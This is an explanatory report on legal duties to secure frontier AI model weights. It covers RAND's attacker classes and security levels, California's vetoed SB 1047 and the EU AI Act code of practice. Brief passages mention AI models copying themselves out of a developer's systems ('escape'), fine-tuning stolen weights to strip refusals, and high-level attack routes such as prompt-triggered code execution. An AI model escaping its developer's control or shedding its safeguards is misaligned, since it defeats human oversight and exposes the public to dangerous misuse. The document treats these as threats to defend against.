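# Legal Requirements for Securing Frontier AI Model Weights

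## Model weights, how they can be stolen, and how protection is graded

The weights of an AI model are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. A large language model has billions or more, and the files can run to terabytes. Anyone with a copy of those files can run the model without the developer's permission or knowledge. Developers publish the weights of some models and keep others private. Since 2023, lawmakers and officials in the United States and Europe have begun to regulate how developers protect private weights, through statutes, codes of practice, export rules and defence contracts. Most of these rules concern frontier models, which are among the most capable of their time, and their drafters must decide how much protection is enough and against which attackers.

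Much of the debate on that question uses terms from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a study written for the American research organisation RAND. The study lists the ways an attacker could steal weights, sorts attackers into five classes and describes five matching levels of security.

### Where the copies are

A developer usually has more than one copy of a model's weights to protect. Nevo and colleagues list five settings in which a model needs protection: the cluster of machines that trains it, the research environment where staff adapt it, the company's internal use, the inference servers that answer the public's queries, and the premises of any other organisation that runs the model itself. Copies also end up on staff devices. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a conference talk on data centres and weights, said that researchers at some laboratories still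 had weights on their laptops, though the practice would probably become less common.

Each additional location where model weights are stored adds another network that must be secured. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes an October 2023 statement in which OpenAI wrote that it did not distribute its unreleased weights outside the company and its partner Microsoft. Even under that policy, a breach at either company could have exposed the weights.

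Weights are still easier to guard than a model's other ingredients. The architecture, or the structure of the model before training, is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and many staff need to know it. Training data often come from public sources. Weights are bulky, so copying them takes time and leaves traces, and most people who work with them never need to read the raw files. Nevo and colleagues concentrated on weights because they are valuable and relatively easy to protect, which also makes them a convenient subject for a legal duty.

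### What a thief gets

Stealing weights lets an attacker skip nearly all the cost of building a model. Nevo and colleagues cite reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. They estimate that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). In the 80,000 Hours interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo put the saving at hundreds of millions of dollars at least, before counting talent and infrastructure. The thief still needs suitable computers and the model's architecture, which it may be possible to work out from the weights.

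The thief also escapes the developer's safeguards. The developer monitors queries on its own servers, blocks dangerous ones and closes abusive accounts, but it can't do this for a copy on someone else's machines. Developers also train their models to refuse certain requests, but anyone who has the weights can remove these refusals by training the model further on examples in which it complies. Thiergart considers the loss of these safeguards much more serious than the loss of expensive intellectual property.

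A developer can change a stolen password or cancel a stolen key, but it cannot reverse the theft of model weights. The copied weights keep working, and the developer cannot recall them or know how many further copies exist. Nevo and colleagues count one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly: a Meta language model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Fines and convictions may deter future carelessness or theft, but they cannot undo a leak, so the rules concentrate on what the developer does beforehand.

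Developers already have a strong commercial motive to protect their model weights, and the main argument over legislation is whether that motive is enough. The case for a law is that a company weighs its own losses, while people outside it would bear much of the harm if a stolen model helped with weapons or cyberattacks. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studied seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and found that the bodies behind them had all started from the belief that market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards. The case against a law, which the study also gives, is that overly strict requirements could slow innovation, shut out small firms and weaken American competitiveness.

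### Who the attackers are

Nevo and colleagues grade attackers by operational capacity (OC), which combines people, time, money and prior access. The budgets below are maximums for a single operation.

| Class | Typical attacker | Rough scale of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
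| OC3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or one employee with few resources but real access |
| OC4 | Leading state services, in their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, plus state resources such as legal cover |
| OC5 | The strongest states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion |

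The boundary between OC3 and OC4 matters most for law because it roughly separates criminals from governments. The top cyber-capable states can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year. OC5 covers only the few operations that such a state prioritizes most. OC3 includes both insiders and criminal syndicates because defending against either costs about the same, although the defences only partly overlap.

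RAND reused these classes unchanged in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a July 2026 study of how to protect research secrets.

### Thirty-eight ways in

The 2024 study lists 38 attack vectors in nine categories. An attack vector is a distinct method that brings an attacker closer to the weights. In interviews for the study, 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies were asked how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method. The table shows one method from each category and gives the probability bands that the study's five-point scores represent.

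| Category | Example | OC1 | OC3 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Using a known flaw on a machine that nobody has updated | 40–60% | 60–80% | over 80% |
| Compromising credentials | Tricking an employee into giving up a login | 40–60% | over 80% | over 80% |
| Undermining access controls | Breaking the encryption or authentication behind them | up to 20% | 20–40% | 40–60% |
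| Bypassing the security system | Finding an extra, less secure copy | 20–40% | 40–60% | over 80% |
| AI-specific attacks | Sending a prompt that makes the surrounding software run the attacker's code | 20–40% | 60–80% | 60–80% |
| Reaching closed data or networks | Tapping communications | up to 20% | 20–40% | over 80% |
| Physical access | Planting a portable device, such as a doctored USB cable | 20–40% | 60–80% | 60–80% |
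| Supply chain | Tampering with outside code that the developer builds into its own | up to 20% | 60–80% | over 80% |
| Human intelligence | Bribing an employee | up to 20% | 60–80% | over 80% |

Real attacks combine several methods. An appendix to the study's online edition (RAND, 2024) describes how intruders got into the password-manager company LastPass. They exploited a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer, although a fix had been available for more than two years. They then installed a program that recorded keystrokes and used the password it captured to open sensitive company material. The intruders who breached the retailer Target got in through its heating and air-conditioning contractor. Neither break-in required a state's resources, and either method could succeed against a developer with strong encryption.

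The percentages have several limits as a guide for regulators. They assume a target with only SL1 protection, the lowest of RAND's levels, so they overstate the odds against a better-defended laboratory. "Success" means completing a step that brings the attacker nearer to the weights, and several more steps may remain. The scores are also a rough centre of expert opinion, and most experts commented on only a minority of the methods. Other factors make the true risk higher than the percentages suggest. Each figure describes one operation, but attackers can try again. If a method had a 20 percent chance each time and the attempts were independent, ten attempts would succeed at least once in about 89 percent of cases. Many of the national security experts also said that the vast majority of the major state operations they knew of had never become public, so a list that relies on known cases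 will lean towards cruder methods.

Some attack methods barely matter unless the attacker is a government, so a company that plans only for criminals could reasonably ignore them. For example, placing an agent as a job candidate scores at the bottom of the scale for everyone up to OC3, but 40 to 60 percent for OC4 and over 80 percent for OC5. The study's text counts eight such methods, though its table of scores contains nine.

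### The five security levels

Each security level (SL) is the protection a system needs against the attacker class of the same number, and it includes every measure from the levels below. The definitions are worded less confidently at higher levels. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" syndicates and insiders, and an SL4 system can likely thwart most standard operations by leading state services. An SL5 system is defined only as one that someone could plausibly claim would thwart most top-priority operations.

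SL1 is what a company gets from ordinary commercial products: multi-factor authentication, access logs, and a reputable cloud provider. SL2 largely means applying basic security measures everywhere. The company stores weights only on servers, never on local devices, and keeps the encryption keys in a dedicated management system. Staff log in for sensitive work with physical security keys, guards control entry to the data centre, and outsiders review the defences. Nevo and colleagues point out that SL2 does not cover insiders, who are among the biggest remaining risks at that level.

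SL3 adds protection against insiders. Authorised staff work with the weights through a software interface that makes copying hard, rather than handling the files directly. Sensitive actions need approval from more than one person. The company runs an insider threat programme, hires elite outside teams to attack its systems, and keeps two independent layers of security so that one failure does not expose the weights. SL3 also includes the controls in NIST SP 800-171, a US government catalogue also used in defence contracting.

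At SL4 the developer relies on hardware rather than software to protect the critical points. For example, it physically limits how fast data can leave the machines that store the weights. At one megabyte per second, a thief would need about 23 days to take out a two-terabyte file, which gives the defenders time to notice. Another example is confidential computing, in which the processor keeps data encrypted even while working on it. The developer also vets its investors, periodically tests its employees' integrity, and maintains four independent layers of security.

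SL5 calls for eight layers of security. Everything except weights in production use sits on a network with no connection to the outside world, nobody enters unsupervised, and protection matches what the US government requires for its most closely held secrets. In 2024, "Securing AI Model Weights" judged SL5 impossible to achieve at the time and expected that developers would need help from the national security community. A cross-industry task force has since set out to make it available.

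The experts interviewed largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and differed over details at SL3. They disagreed more about SL4 and SL5, with some thinking the SL3 measures would stop every attacker and others thinking no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. A legislature could therefore base an SL2 requirement on something close to a professional consensus, but to require SL4 it would have to choose between conflicting expert views.

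Nevo and colleagues offer their lists for RAND's security levels as preliminary benchmarks to inform security teams, and call them "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". They add that judging which real systems meet a given level is difficult and even controversial. When a company says it meets SL3, RAND has not checked the claim, and two honest assessors could disagree about it. Public evidence of where companies stand is therefore weak. Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 task force, estimated in May 2025 that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few had perhaps begun on SL4, and that some were much lower. This estimate was an informal impression from dealing with the companies and is now a year and a half old.

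### From a promise to four kinds of duty

The phrase "unreleased model weights", which many of the legal texts use, goes back to voluntary commitments by seven leading AI companies that President Joe Biden's administration announced in July 2023. The third of the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) reads, "Invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights." The companies promised to limit access to people whose jobs require it, run a robust programme for detecting insider threats, and store and use the weights in a suitably secure environment. The promise covered only models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any others then on the market. Eight more companies joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from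 Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

Two choices in that text carried over into law. The first was the word "unreleased", which means the pledge stops covering a model once its developer publishes the weights. Binding texts later adopted this wording, among them California's 2025 disclosure law. The second was to measure adequate protection by the care a company takes of its own most valuable trade secrets. This made each company's own practice the standard, although officials were already concerned about foreign governments. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that the head of the National Security Agency had warned that adversaries such as China might try to steal leading companies' models. The companies meant the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

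The binding rules take four forms, sometimes in combination.

A reasonableness standard requires the developer to take reasonable or appropriate precautions. The details are judged case by case, often by a court or regulator after something has gone wrong. Such a duty can become stricter as attackers improve, without new legislation, but a developer may learn only in litigation that its precautions fell short.

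Enumerated controls are specific measures that the rule names, such as multi-factor authentication or background checks. An auditor can verify them one by one, and the developer knows in advance what to do. Nevo and colleagues warn that an overly prescriptive list can distract an organisation from its particular needs. They also warn that under more flexible rules, an organisation may follow the instructions faithfully and remain insecure.

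Under a disclosure duty, the developer publishes its own security practices and must then follow them. The legislature does not have to decide what good security is. A developer with modest practices can comply if it describes them truthfully, so the pressure to do better has to come from the customers, journalists, investors, and rival firms that read the disclosures.

The remaining form makes security a condition of something the developer wants, such as an export licence or a government contract. The state can then demand a lot without passing a general law, but only from companies that want what it offers. Mitch and colleagues rated one version, a federal authorisation that AI developers would need before selling to the government, as medium for both the security it would achieve and likely compliance, because firms could stay out. They rated mandatory, government-enforced standards as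 high on both counts but the most burdensome for industry. These ratings are judgements by analogy with older industries, since no such regime existed for AI. For the mandatory standards, they proposed combining specific controls with required outcomes, scaling both to risk, and making protection against nation-states an explicit goal.

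## California's SB 1047: reasonable protection, even against state-grade attackers

In 2024, California nearly made protecting model weights a general legal duty. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February. Three advocacy groups sponsored it, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, and business associations such as the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it. Both houses passed the final text at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. No court ever interpreted the bill, so we have to infer its meaning from its wording and from how supporters and opponents read it at the time.

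California law already makes people liable for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, as the Senate Judiciary Committee noted in *SB 1047* (2024), its analysis of an early version of the bill. A developer that let a thief take a dangerous model might therefore have faced lawsuits even without SB 1047, but only after someone had been harmed. The bill would have applied earlier, by setting requirements for developers to meet before training began. It would also have let the state's Attorney General sue over violations.

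### The security clause, phrase by phrase

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required developers to implement "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" before they started to train a model that the bill covered. This duty was in section 22603(a)(1) of the enrolled text, the version that both houses approved and sent to the governor. The protections had to guard against unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe changes made after training, and be "appropriate in light of the risks", including those "from advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors".

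The timing mattered because a model can be worth stealing long before its release. Developers save copies of the weights during training and may test a finished model internally for months. A duty that began at release would not have covered either period. The bill also required developers to re-evaluate their protections every year.

Administrative protections are rules about people, such as who may handle the weights and who must approve a transfer. Technical protections include encryption and access controls, and physical ones include guards at the data centre. The bill named no specific measures. The unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, apparently the work of the bill's supporters, presents this as a strength of the bill because developers were free to decide how to attain adequate cybersecurity.

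"Reasonable" limited the bill's demands to what a sensible company would do in the same position. "Appropriate" tied them to the danger of the particular model, so two models of the same size could need different protection if only one could help a novice make a pathogen. The drafters were most concerned about what the bill called critical harms: mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from serious crimes that a model commits with little human oversight; and harms of comparable gravity.

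The phrase about unsafe changes covered fine-tuning (further training on new data), connecting the model to new tools, and removing its safeguards. Such changes can take little data. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection compared two figures in *SB 1047*, a June 2024 analysis. OpenAI had said that its models' behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. A leaked specification, which the staff warned might be unreliable, put GPT-4's original training at 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many. An intruder with brief access could therefore alter a model without copying it.

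Finally, the clause covered every "covered model derivative" under the developer's control, including exact copies. An earlier draft had exempted derivatives from most of the bill. The committee noticed that a developer could train a model, copy it to other hardware, and claim that the copy was exempt. This would have been a serious gap in weight security, because RAND's list of attack methods includes finding an extra, less secure copy. The committee closed the gap in June. The clause still did not cover copies that other people had downloaded after an open release, because the developer did not control them.

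### Who counted as a sophisticated attacker

The bill defined an advanced persistent threat as an adversary with "sophisticated levels of expertise and significant resources" that can attack in several ways, including by computer, in person and through deception. Such an adversary usually aims to get inside an organisation's computer systems and extend its presence there, so that it can copy out information or disrupt the organisation's work, immediately or later.

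The definition fits state intelligence services best, though it does not mention governments and a rich enough criminal group could meet it. It covers RAND's OC4 and OC5 categories, and perhaps the top of OC3. It also has no upper limit, so it includes the top-priority state operations that some of RAND's experts thought no system could seriously hinder. The definition therefore did not establish how much protection a developer needed, which depended on the meaning of "reasonable."

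Because the clause named advanced persistent threats, a company could not have planned only for criminals and ignored governments. A developer that did nothing about foreign agents among its job applicants, a danger that RAND's scores tie almost entirely to states, would have had trouble calling its protections appropriate.

### Which models the bill covered

The bill covered a new model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations (individual arithmetic steps) and the developer reasonably estimated that this computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. In June 2024 the Assembly committee estimated that the most advanced models had used about a tenth of that many operations, so the bill was aimed mostly at models that did not exist yet.

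The number of operations decided whether the bill applied when computing cost more than $1 per 10^18 operations, and the dollar threshold decided when it cost less. At half that price, a developer could use up to 2 × 10^26 operations before the duty began. From 2027 the state's Government Operations Agency could change the operations threshold but not the dollar threshold, which rose only with inflation. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, expected the dollar threshold to decide most cases in practice. As computing got cheaper, a model as capable as those the drafters worried about in 2024 could fall below that threshold, and the bill would no longer require its developer to secure it. The committee acknowledged this problem and said that the Legislature might have to amend the figure.

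The bill treated anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, as the developer of a new covered model, which they had to secure. For lighter modifications, the original developer stayed responsible for the copies it controlled.

SB 1047's enrolled text counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excluded a copy fine-tuned for $1 million. This looks like a drafting error. The supporters' summary describes a derivative as any copy or modified version, and Mowshowitz likewise treated low-cost fine-tunes as the original developer's responsibility. The bill also said it should be construed liberally, so a court would probably have counted these copies as derivatives too.

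### Checking a duty with no checklist

Other parts of section 22603 gave outsiders some means of checking whether a developer's protections were good enough, mainly through a written "safety and security protocol". The developer had to describe in detail how it would meet its obligations under the bill, including the security duty, and state the protocol's requirements objectively enough for a third party to tell whether staff had followed them. Senior employees had to be responsible for compliance. The developer had to publish the protocol but could redact it to protect public safety, trade secrets or confidential information. Developers would probably have redacted details of how they guarded their weights, so the public would probably have learned less about this part than about the rest. The Attorney General could ask for the full version.

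The bill would also have required developers to "consider", but not necessarily follow, industry best practices and guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US AI Safety Institute, the Government Operations Agency and other reputable bodies. Mowshowitz called this a weak standard, meant to make clear that such guidance counts when a court decides what is reasonable. If NIST had published a method for securing weights, a developer could have chosen a different one, but would have needed a good explanation if the weights were stolen.

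From January 2026, the bill would have required an independent auditor to assess each developer's compliance every year and record any failures. The developer would also have had to publish the auditor's report, with redactions. While a model was in commercial or public use, the chief technology officer or someone more senior would have had to sign an annual statement explaining how they had verified compliance and assessing the risk that the protocol might not be enough. A developer that kept a model entirely in-house might have avoided the annual statement, but it would still have had to submit a first statement within 30 days of using the model for anything beyond training and testing.

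The bill required a developer to report a safety incident to the Attorney General within 72 hours of knowing about it or having good reason to believe it had happened. Safety incidents included theft, inadvertent release and "escape" of the weights, but only if they demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. A company that lost the weights of a model it considered harmless could therefore have decided not to report the loss. The rule also could not help with thefts that nobody noticed, and skilled state attackers try hard to avoid detection.

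The bill also barred developers from retaliating against employees who reported suspected violations to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner. A security engineer who thought a developer's safeguards were inadequate could have reported the problem to the state before any theft took place.

### How a court would have judged reasonable care

Section 22606(b) listed four considerations for deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care. They were relevant but not conclusive:

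- the quality of its safety and security protocol
- how faithfully it had implemented and followed that protocol
- whether the protocol and its implementation were inferior, comparable or superior to those of developers of comparably powerful models
- how rigorously it had investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risks of critical harm

The security clause would have required "reasonable" protections, while the list concerns "reasonable care", and a defendant might have argued that the difference mattered. A court would very likely have used the list anyway, since the protocol had to describe the security measures.

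The first two considerations cover both the quality of a company's protocol and its implementation. A thin protocol would count against the company even if it was easy to follow, and so would an ambitious one that staff ignored.

The comparison with other developers is the most interesting of the four for weight security, because it made the legal standard depend on what rivals were doing. If two laboratories kept their weights behind an interface that prevents copying and a third let staff download them to laptops, the third would have struggled to defend itself in court. The comparison helps much less when every laboratory has the same weakness. Thiergart's rough estimate suggested that most frontier laboratories were still below SL4, the level meant for state attackers. If so, a developer at SL3 could have argued that it matched or beat its peers, even though all of them were probably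 too weak against the attackers the bill named. The Attorney General could have answered that the comparison was not conclusive and that the bill required protections appropriate to the risks, and the bill's wording does not settle which argument would have won.

### Fines and court orders

The maximum fine for a first violation was 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, at market prices. For any later violation, it was 30 percent. If the computing cost $100 million, the developer faced a fine of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for a later one.

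Poor security could lead to a fine only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, damage to property, or "theft or misappropriation of property", or created an imminent risk or threat to public safety. If a court regarded weights as property, the theft clause might have justified a fine for a break-in that succeeded because of inadequate protections, even before anyone had misused the stolen model. The bill did not settle whether weights are property, and the supporters' summary mentions only harm and imminent risk.

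The Attorney General could also seek damages, including punitive damages, which were not capped as the fines were. Damages were probably a greater worry than fines for a company deciding how much to spend on security. The Attorney General could seek an injunction too, and the enrolled text did not require any harm for this, so in principle the state could have gone to court to make a laboratory fix its defences before a theft. Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, thought this would be possible only in dire situations and regarded the limits on fines as a big compromise.

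### What changed between April and August

The bill kept its reference to advanced persistent threats through all its amendments, but the surrounding wording and rules changed a good deal. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as amended on 8 April, is a useful starting point. The June column in the table shows the Assembly committee's amendments.

| Provision | 8 April | June | Enrolled, August |
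|---|---|---|---|
| Theft and escape of weights in the security clause | Named | Not named | Not named |
| "Reasonable" before "protections" | No | No | Yes |
| Models that the developer judged safe | Exempt | Covered | Covered |
| Outside guidance | Implement all of it | Consider it | Consider it |
| Outside audit | "As appropriate" | Required from 2028 | Required every year from 2026 |
| Basis for fines | Development cost, excluding labour | Development cost, excluding labour | Computing cost |
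| Fines only after harm or imminent risk | No | No | Yes |

In April the clause required developers to prevent "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, or inadvertent release or escape" of weights from their custody. The committee removed those words in June, describing such edits only as clarifying the bill's scope and requirements. The deletion changed little for theft, since a thief's access is unauthorised by definition. It is less clear that "unauthorized access" or "misuse" covers an employee who publishes the files by mistake or a model that copies itself out. Accidental release and escape both remained on the list of incidents to report, so the final bill was more explicit about reporting them than about preventing them.

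The April exemption would have had a larger effect, because a developer could avoid the security duty by declaring before training that a model would have no hazardous capability. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The committee agreed that the exemption was confusing and removed it. Every covered model then needed protection, but only as much as was "appropriate in light of the risks."

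The April version of the bill required developers to implement all covered guidance, which included guidance from NIST and a proposed state Frontier Model Division, along with industry best practices. If NIST had published a list of security measures for weights, the whole list could have become compulsory in California without another vote. After June, the bill required developers only to consider the guidance.

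Under the April version of the bill, the Attorney General could seek a fine without showing any harm, but could get an injunction or an order to delete a model only after harm or an imminent risk. By August, the bill required harm or an imminent risk for fines but not for injunctions. Mowshowitz traced many of the final changes to suggestions from the AI company Anthropic. He noted that throughout the bill "reasonable assurance" had become "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in American negligence law.

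### The objection that no one could comply

In August 2024, as the bill was heading to the governor, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum called the reference to sophisticated attackers the bill's single biggest flaw. *A Major Flaw in SP1047 re APTs and Sophisticated Threat Actors* (the title gets the bill's name wrong) argued that no one can keep a patient and dedicated adversary out of a network, because software has flaws, people make mistakes, and attackers on the most secure systems usually exploit both. It added that the war between Russia and Ukraine had repeatedly shown that even heavily fortified networks can be breached.

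The author also argued that the compulsory auditor would give attackers a way in, because hardly anyone refuses to open an attachment from their own auditor. The author added that security software vendors exclude most of their liability by contract, so the AI developer would pay for a failure that was partly the vendor's fault. The author wanted the federal government to regulate software vendors first.

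Commenters replied that the author had misread the duty. One pointed out that the clause required appropriate protections and did not make developers strictly liable for attacks, so a company with appropriate protections had not broken the law, even if an attacker got through. Another said laboratories would be fined for failing to implement protections, not for a breach alone. On vendors, a commenter argued that large companies can negotiate their contracts and buy insurance. A security vendor would be a poor insurer anyway, because one faulty product could bring claims from all its customers at once.

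The commenters were right on the main point, and the enrolled text supports them more strongly than the passage they were discussing. The post quotes an older version of the clause, without the word "reasonable". The law firm blog Inside Global Tech summarised the passed version as requiring protections "reasonably designed" to prevent access and misuse, which means the test is whether the precautions were reasonable, not whether they worked.

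The author answered that investigators would almost always blame the laboratory after a breach. This argument has some merit, because the final bill allowed fines only after harm or an imminent threat, so a court considering a fine for poor security would usually have been looking at defences that had already failed. Precautions that seemed sensible beforehand can look careless once it is known how the attacker got in. The four considerations gave a developer some protection by directing attention to its plans, records and peers, and a company with thorough records would have been much better placed than one without.

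Auditors would have posed a real but manageable security risk. The bill entitled them to unredacted documents needed for the audit and did not mention access to the weights. Those documents would still have been valuable to a spy, so the auditor's security would have mattered.

### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting mainly to its scope (Newsom, 2024, *SB 1047 Veto Message*). He wrote that by focusing only on the most expensive and largest models, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operates in a high-risk setting, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He argued that any rules had to be based on an empirical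 analysis of where AI capabilities were heading.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he disagreed with people who said that the state had no role in addressing the national security implications of AI. In a California State Senate press release, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund called the veto an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble" with public safety.

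Newsom's veto message does not mention the security clause, and some of his reasons apply to it better than others. His point about size applies, since the theft of a small but dangerous model could do great harm and the bill would not have required anyone to guard it. His point about deployment is much weaker for stolen weights, because a thief could put a model to harmful use even if its developer used it only for harmless tasks.

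## The EU AI Act and its code of practice: a stated goal and a list of measures

The European Union had already enacted a similar binding duty when Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Article 55(1)(d) requires developers of the most advanced models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for each model and its physical infrastructure. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026.

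The article does not define "adequate", which is as open to interpretation as SB 1047's "reasonable". Recital 115 of the Act lists accidental leakage, unauthorised release and theft among the dangers, and suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and data sets, but recitals only explain a law's purpose and create no duties. Unlike California, the EU then had experts write a detailed code of practice that developers can follow to show that their protection is adequate.

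### Who has the duty, and what signing the code does

Article 55 covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the models at the frontier of capability. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 1047's figure. It sets no dollar threshold. The experts who chaired the drafting thought the compute threshold would soon be too low. In a statement reproduced in the *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the code from the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, they wrote that they had assumed only 5 to 15 companies would have these obligations. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to update it. If it does not, the same security rules will apply to companies whose weights few spies would try to steal.

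Under Article 55(2), a developer can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a formal technical standard. A developer that does not sign still has the duty and must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting it. Independent experts appointed by the Commission spent nine months on the code's safety and security chapter, which came out on 10 July 2025. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues state at the outset of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Signing still helps a developer, because it then knows what the regulator will look for, and because Article 101 of the Act requires the Commission to take code commitments into account when it sets a fine.

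### From a goal to a set of measures

In Commitment 6 of the code, signatories promise enough security throughout a model's life to keep the risks from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release "acceptable". The commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights are already public, and it ends when the developer publishes or securely deletes the weights.

The developer decides how much risk is acceptable, within limits. For each major risk, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, it must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. It must explain how it uses the tiers to judge the risk, and add a safety margin in case its protections fail. If the risk is not acceptable, the developer may not continue developing, releasing or using the model until it has dealt with the problem, so poor protection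 of the weights could in principle halt a training run.

The developer first writes a Security Goal, which specifies the attackers that its protections are meant to stop (Measure 6.1). In setting the goal, the developer must take into account the current and expected capabilities of its models. It then puts in place security measures that meet the goal, including those in Appendix 4 of the code (Measure 6.2). It may phase them in as a model's capabilities grow.

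Each entry in Appendix 4 pairs an objective with a measure. For example, the objective of reducing the risk from malware and malicious portable devices is paired with a policy on removable media. The code allows a company to use a different measure if it achieves the same objective, but not to drop the objective. A company that disabled the USB ports on its machines could therefore probably do without much of a policy.

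This design avoids some of the problems that Nevo and colleagues foresaw with prescriptive lists, because a developer with unusual systems can substitute other measures where the listed ones don't fit. The drawback is that the developer is the first to judge whether a substitute is as good as the measure it replaces.

### The attackers a developer must name

A Security Goal must cover "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors". The code's glossary defines the first two terms but not the third.

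A non-state external threat is an operation by the equivalent of roughly ten experienced security professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on it. They already have substantial attack infrastructure but no access to the target. This is RAND's OC3 class with the budget in euros instead of dollars. A criminal group with €5 million to spend falls outside the definition, so a developer would have to include it among the other expected attackers.

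The definition of insider threats is much wider. It covers disgruntled employees, senior managers, industrial spies who have infiltrated the company, AI models that copy themselves out of the company's systems, and accidental leaks. Unlike the definition of outsiders, it sets no limit on the insider's money or skill and does not exclude governments. A foreign intelligence officer who gets a job at the laboratory therefore seems to count as an insider, so the code covers one of the methods used mainly by states.

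The code doesn't explicitly mention governments that attack from outside. A developer has to include them in its security goal only if they are "expected", and the code doesn't specify whose expectation counts. But under the code's glossary, "including" introduces the minimum that a term requires, so the goal must cover other expected attackers. A company that expects state attacks but leaves them out of its goal has therefore not met Measure 6.1.

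A leading laboratory would struggle to argue that it does not expect state attackers, given the public warnings by American officials. But a developer could name state attackers and still aim to stop only a modest operation, not the best-funded one, because the code does not specify how capable those attackers are. SB 1047 named advanced persistent threats but required only reasonable protections. The EU code is firmer about the criminals and insiders a developer has to stop, and vaguer about states.

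### What Appendix 4 contains

The appendix has five parts. The first, on general security, is close to what any careful technology company does. Staff log in with multi-factor authentication and strong passwords and do not share accounts. The company authenticates devices before they join the network and checks every access request, even from inside. It also filters suspicious email, sets rules for portable drives and installs software updates regularly. These measures address the ways ordinary break-ins begin, such as through the out-of-date media software that let intruders into LastPass.

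The part on unreleased weights (the code calls them "parameters") follows the files through storage, transport and use:

- The developer keeps a secure internal register of every device and location that holds the weights. This counters the thief who looks for a forgotten, badly protected copy.
- Access controls cover every device that stores weights, and an alert goes off if someone copies them to a machine the company does not manage.
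- The weights stay encrypted in transport and storage with at least 256-bit security, and the keys sit in a Trusted Platform Module, a chip built to guard secrets. Someone who steals a disk gets unreadable data.
- Machines decrypt the weights only for legitimate use and only into temporary memory, so that no readable copy remains on a disk afterwards.
- While the weights are in use, confidential computing keeps them unreadable even to an administrator of the server. The processor can also prove to other machines which software is running in its sealed area.
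- Only staff who need to be there may enter the data centre, and the company inspects it regularly for intruders and planted devices.

A model has to be decrypted to run, so an attacker who takes over an account or program with permission to use the weights can get round encryption. The appendix therefore has a separate part on the interfaces through which people and software reach the weights. The developer authorises only the people and programs that need access, enforces this with multi-factor authentication, and reviews the permissions at least every six months. Without such reviews, people who change jobs tend to keep access they no longer need. Security staff or automated tools check the source code of each interface for flaws. The developer also hardens the interfaces, for instance by limiting how fast data can come out, and must limit the number of people who can bypass them. Neither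 the code of practice nor RAND's experts settled on a figure for that limit.

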